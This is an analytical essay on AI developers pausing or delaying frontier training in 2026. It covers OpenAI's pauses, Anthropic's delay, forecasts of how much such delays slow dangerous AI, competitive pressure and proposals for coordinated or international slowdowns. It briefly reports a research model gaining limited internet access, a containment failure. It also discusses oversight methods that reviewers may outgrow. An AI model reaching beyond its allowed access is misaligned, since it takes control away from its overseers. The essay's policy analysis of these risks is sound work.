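Developers have been willing to interrupt training. In August 2026, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release, and kept its largest planned run on hold for longer. This followed the Hugging Face break-in and early evidence about Astra's cybersecurity capability. According to Help Net Security, stricter security has caused significant costs and delays to OpenAI's research.

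From 20 September to 1 October, OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models after a research model gained limited access to the internet. It also held back a finished model, GPT-6.1 Astra. OpenAI says its new requirements slow down releases, which is evidence that safety standards can change a leading company's schedule.

Both pauses were responses to containment failures. A company would notice a model on the internet much sooner than it would notice reviewers approving subtly mistaken research. Holding back GPT-6.1 Astra is a closer precedent for stopping at an oversight limit, because OpenAI acted on a judgement that the model didn't meet its standards.

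Amodei announced the third interruption on 30 November. Anthropic delayed the initial training of its next model from November to January, by at least six weeks, to improve security and alignment. No incident had prompted the delay. WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* reports that the company will extend it if it isn't satisfied with its safety progress by January. That condition matters more than the delay's length because, although a fixed pause gives people time, only one that lasts until the safety work is done would stop a developer at its method's limit.

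However, the six-week delay will barely change when dangerous AI arrives. Eli Lifland (2026) reports in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* that the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, modelled the effect and estimated that dangerous capabilities would arrive a median of 2 to 3 days later, about 5 to 7% of the delay. The group thinks this is a slight underestimate. The effect is small because Anthropic postponed one training run but continued its research, which keeps producing improvements.

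These figures measure different things. Anthropic's safety teams get at least six more weeks before they have to deal with the new model. But if they need much longer than that to replace an oversight method before AI reaches a dangerous level, the delay gives them only a few extra days in total.

Lifland expects more from another Anthropic measure, an experiment in which the company waits 14 days before using each new frontier model to improve later ones. The table shows the projected effects if developers kept up such a wait as AI speeds up its own development. It also includes the 60 to 90 days that Amodei suggests for legislation.

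| Measure | Delay to full automation of AI research | Delay to automation of nearly all white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
| 14-day waiting period | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |
| 60 to 90-day waiting period | About 2 months | About 3.5 to 5 months |

These are all medians with wide uncertainty, and the second row assumes that the rule covers every small improvement to a model from January 2027. A waiting period has a larger effect because it slows the loop in which each model helps to build the next. It also suits a limited oversight method, because reviewers would have two weeks, or three months, to find out whether they can still judge a model before it helps to build the next one.

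### How long can one developer hold back?

A developer's lead over its competitors limits how long it can stop alone. Amodei called six weeks "substantial" because leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and their models are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. A six-week stop would use up half of a three-month lead. If the developer needs four months to replace the failing oversight method, it will lose that lead before the replacement is ready.

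Faster progress makes it harder to pause development and to review new models in time. The evaluation group METR estimated in November that Anthropic was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. At that rate, a six-week pause now gives up as much progress as a twelve-week pause did then, and reviewers have half as long before models improve by the same amount.

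So far, though, the commercial penalty has been smaller than one might expect. Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% on the day it announced the delay. A one-day rise can have many causes, but investors evidently didn't treat the delay as a disaster.

Axios describes the situation as a prisoner's dilemma, in which every company might prefer that all of them slow down, but any company that slows down alone loses ground. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, told Fortune (2026) that temporary slowdowns were a good first step but that the industry needs predictable pacing that outsiders can verify. In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, Mowshowitz argues that companies and governments have to prepare for this before they need it, because by then they may be unable to coordinate.

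*Coordinated Pausing* (2023) proposed that when a model fails a set of tests for dangerous capabilities, its developer should pause some of its work, and other developers should hear about the result and pause related work too. They would all resume only after meeting agreed safety thresholds. The arrangement could also cover oversight limits if the tests measured reviewers as well as models. If one developer's reviewers missed too many planted flaws, all developers at a similar level would pause, so that developer wouldn't fall behind its competitors by reporting the failure.

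Irving wants development to slow down now, and thinks an agreement among fewer than ten people could make that happen. He accepts that it is hard for a company to act alone, but suspects that chief executives find this a convenient excuse, since one company's decision might bring the others much closer to agreeing.

He also points out that slowing down would help oversight directly, because the alignment methods that work may be 2 to 10 times slower than the ones that don't. If a safer procedure turned a two-month training run into a ten-month one, a company with a three-month lead would not have time for it in a race, but would in a coordinated slowdown. Slowing down would then raise the limit of available oversight without requiring a new method.

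Some proposals go much further. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, proposes halting dangerous advances in AI while keeping today's safe applications available. The AI Futures Project would delay superintelligence until 2040 by slowing research, requiring more transparency and spreading power across more companies and countries, according to Axios' *First look* (2026).

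Delaying stronger AI means going without whatever it would have achieved in the meantime. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei recalls that his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. Irving thinks existing models would still bring great benefits, because people have barely begun to learn how to use them, but he admits that stronger models would do more.

Amodei calls stopping "both infeasible and undesirable", and believes that the right choices can make the risks very small. Lifland thinks making them that small would take many years of slowdown. The US lead over China is much shorter than that, so he wants to pause AI research as soon as possible and negotiate an international agreement. Much of their disagreement is about how long it will take, even with AI help, to learn to align a superintelligence. If it takes one year, a limited method and a modest slowdown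 might be enough. But no company's lead would last ten years, so if it takes that long, a method that fails at some level of capability would need an international agreement to keep everyone below that level.

They also disagree about how to slow down. Amodei would block models that reach certain capability thresholds without matching improvements in safety. The AI Futures Project prefers to cap the computing power that companies spend on AI research. Lifland expects that blocking particular models would involve contested judgements, because the science of risk assessment is immature. An inspector could enforce a cap without knowing where any oversight method's limit lies. But a cap would also slow down developers whose methods still work, and would not by itself prevent a company from eventually going past the limit of its methods.
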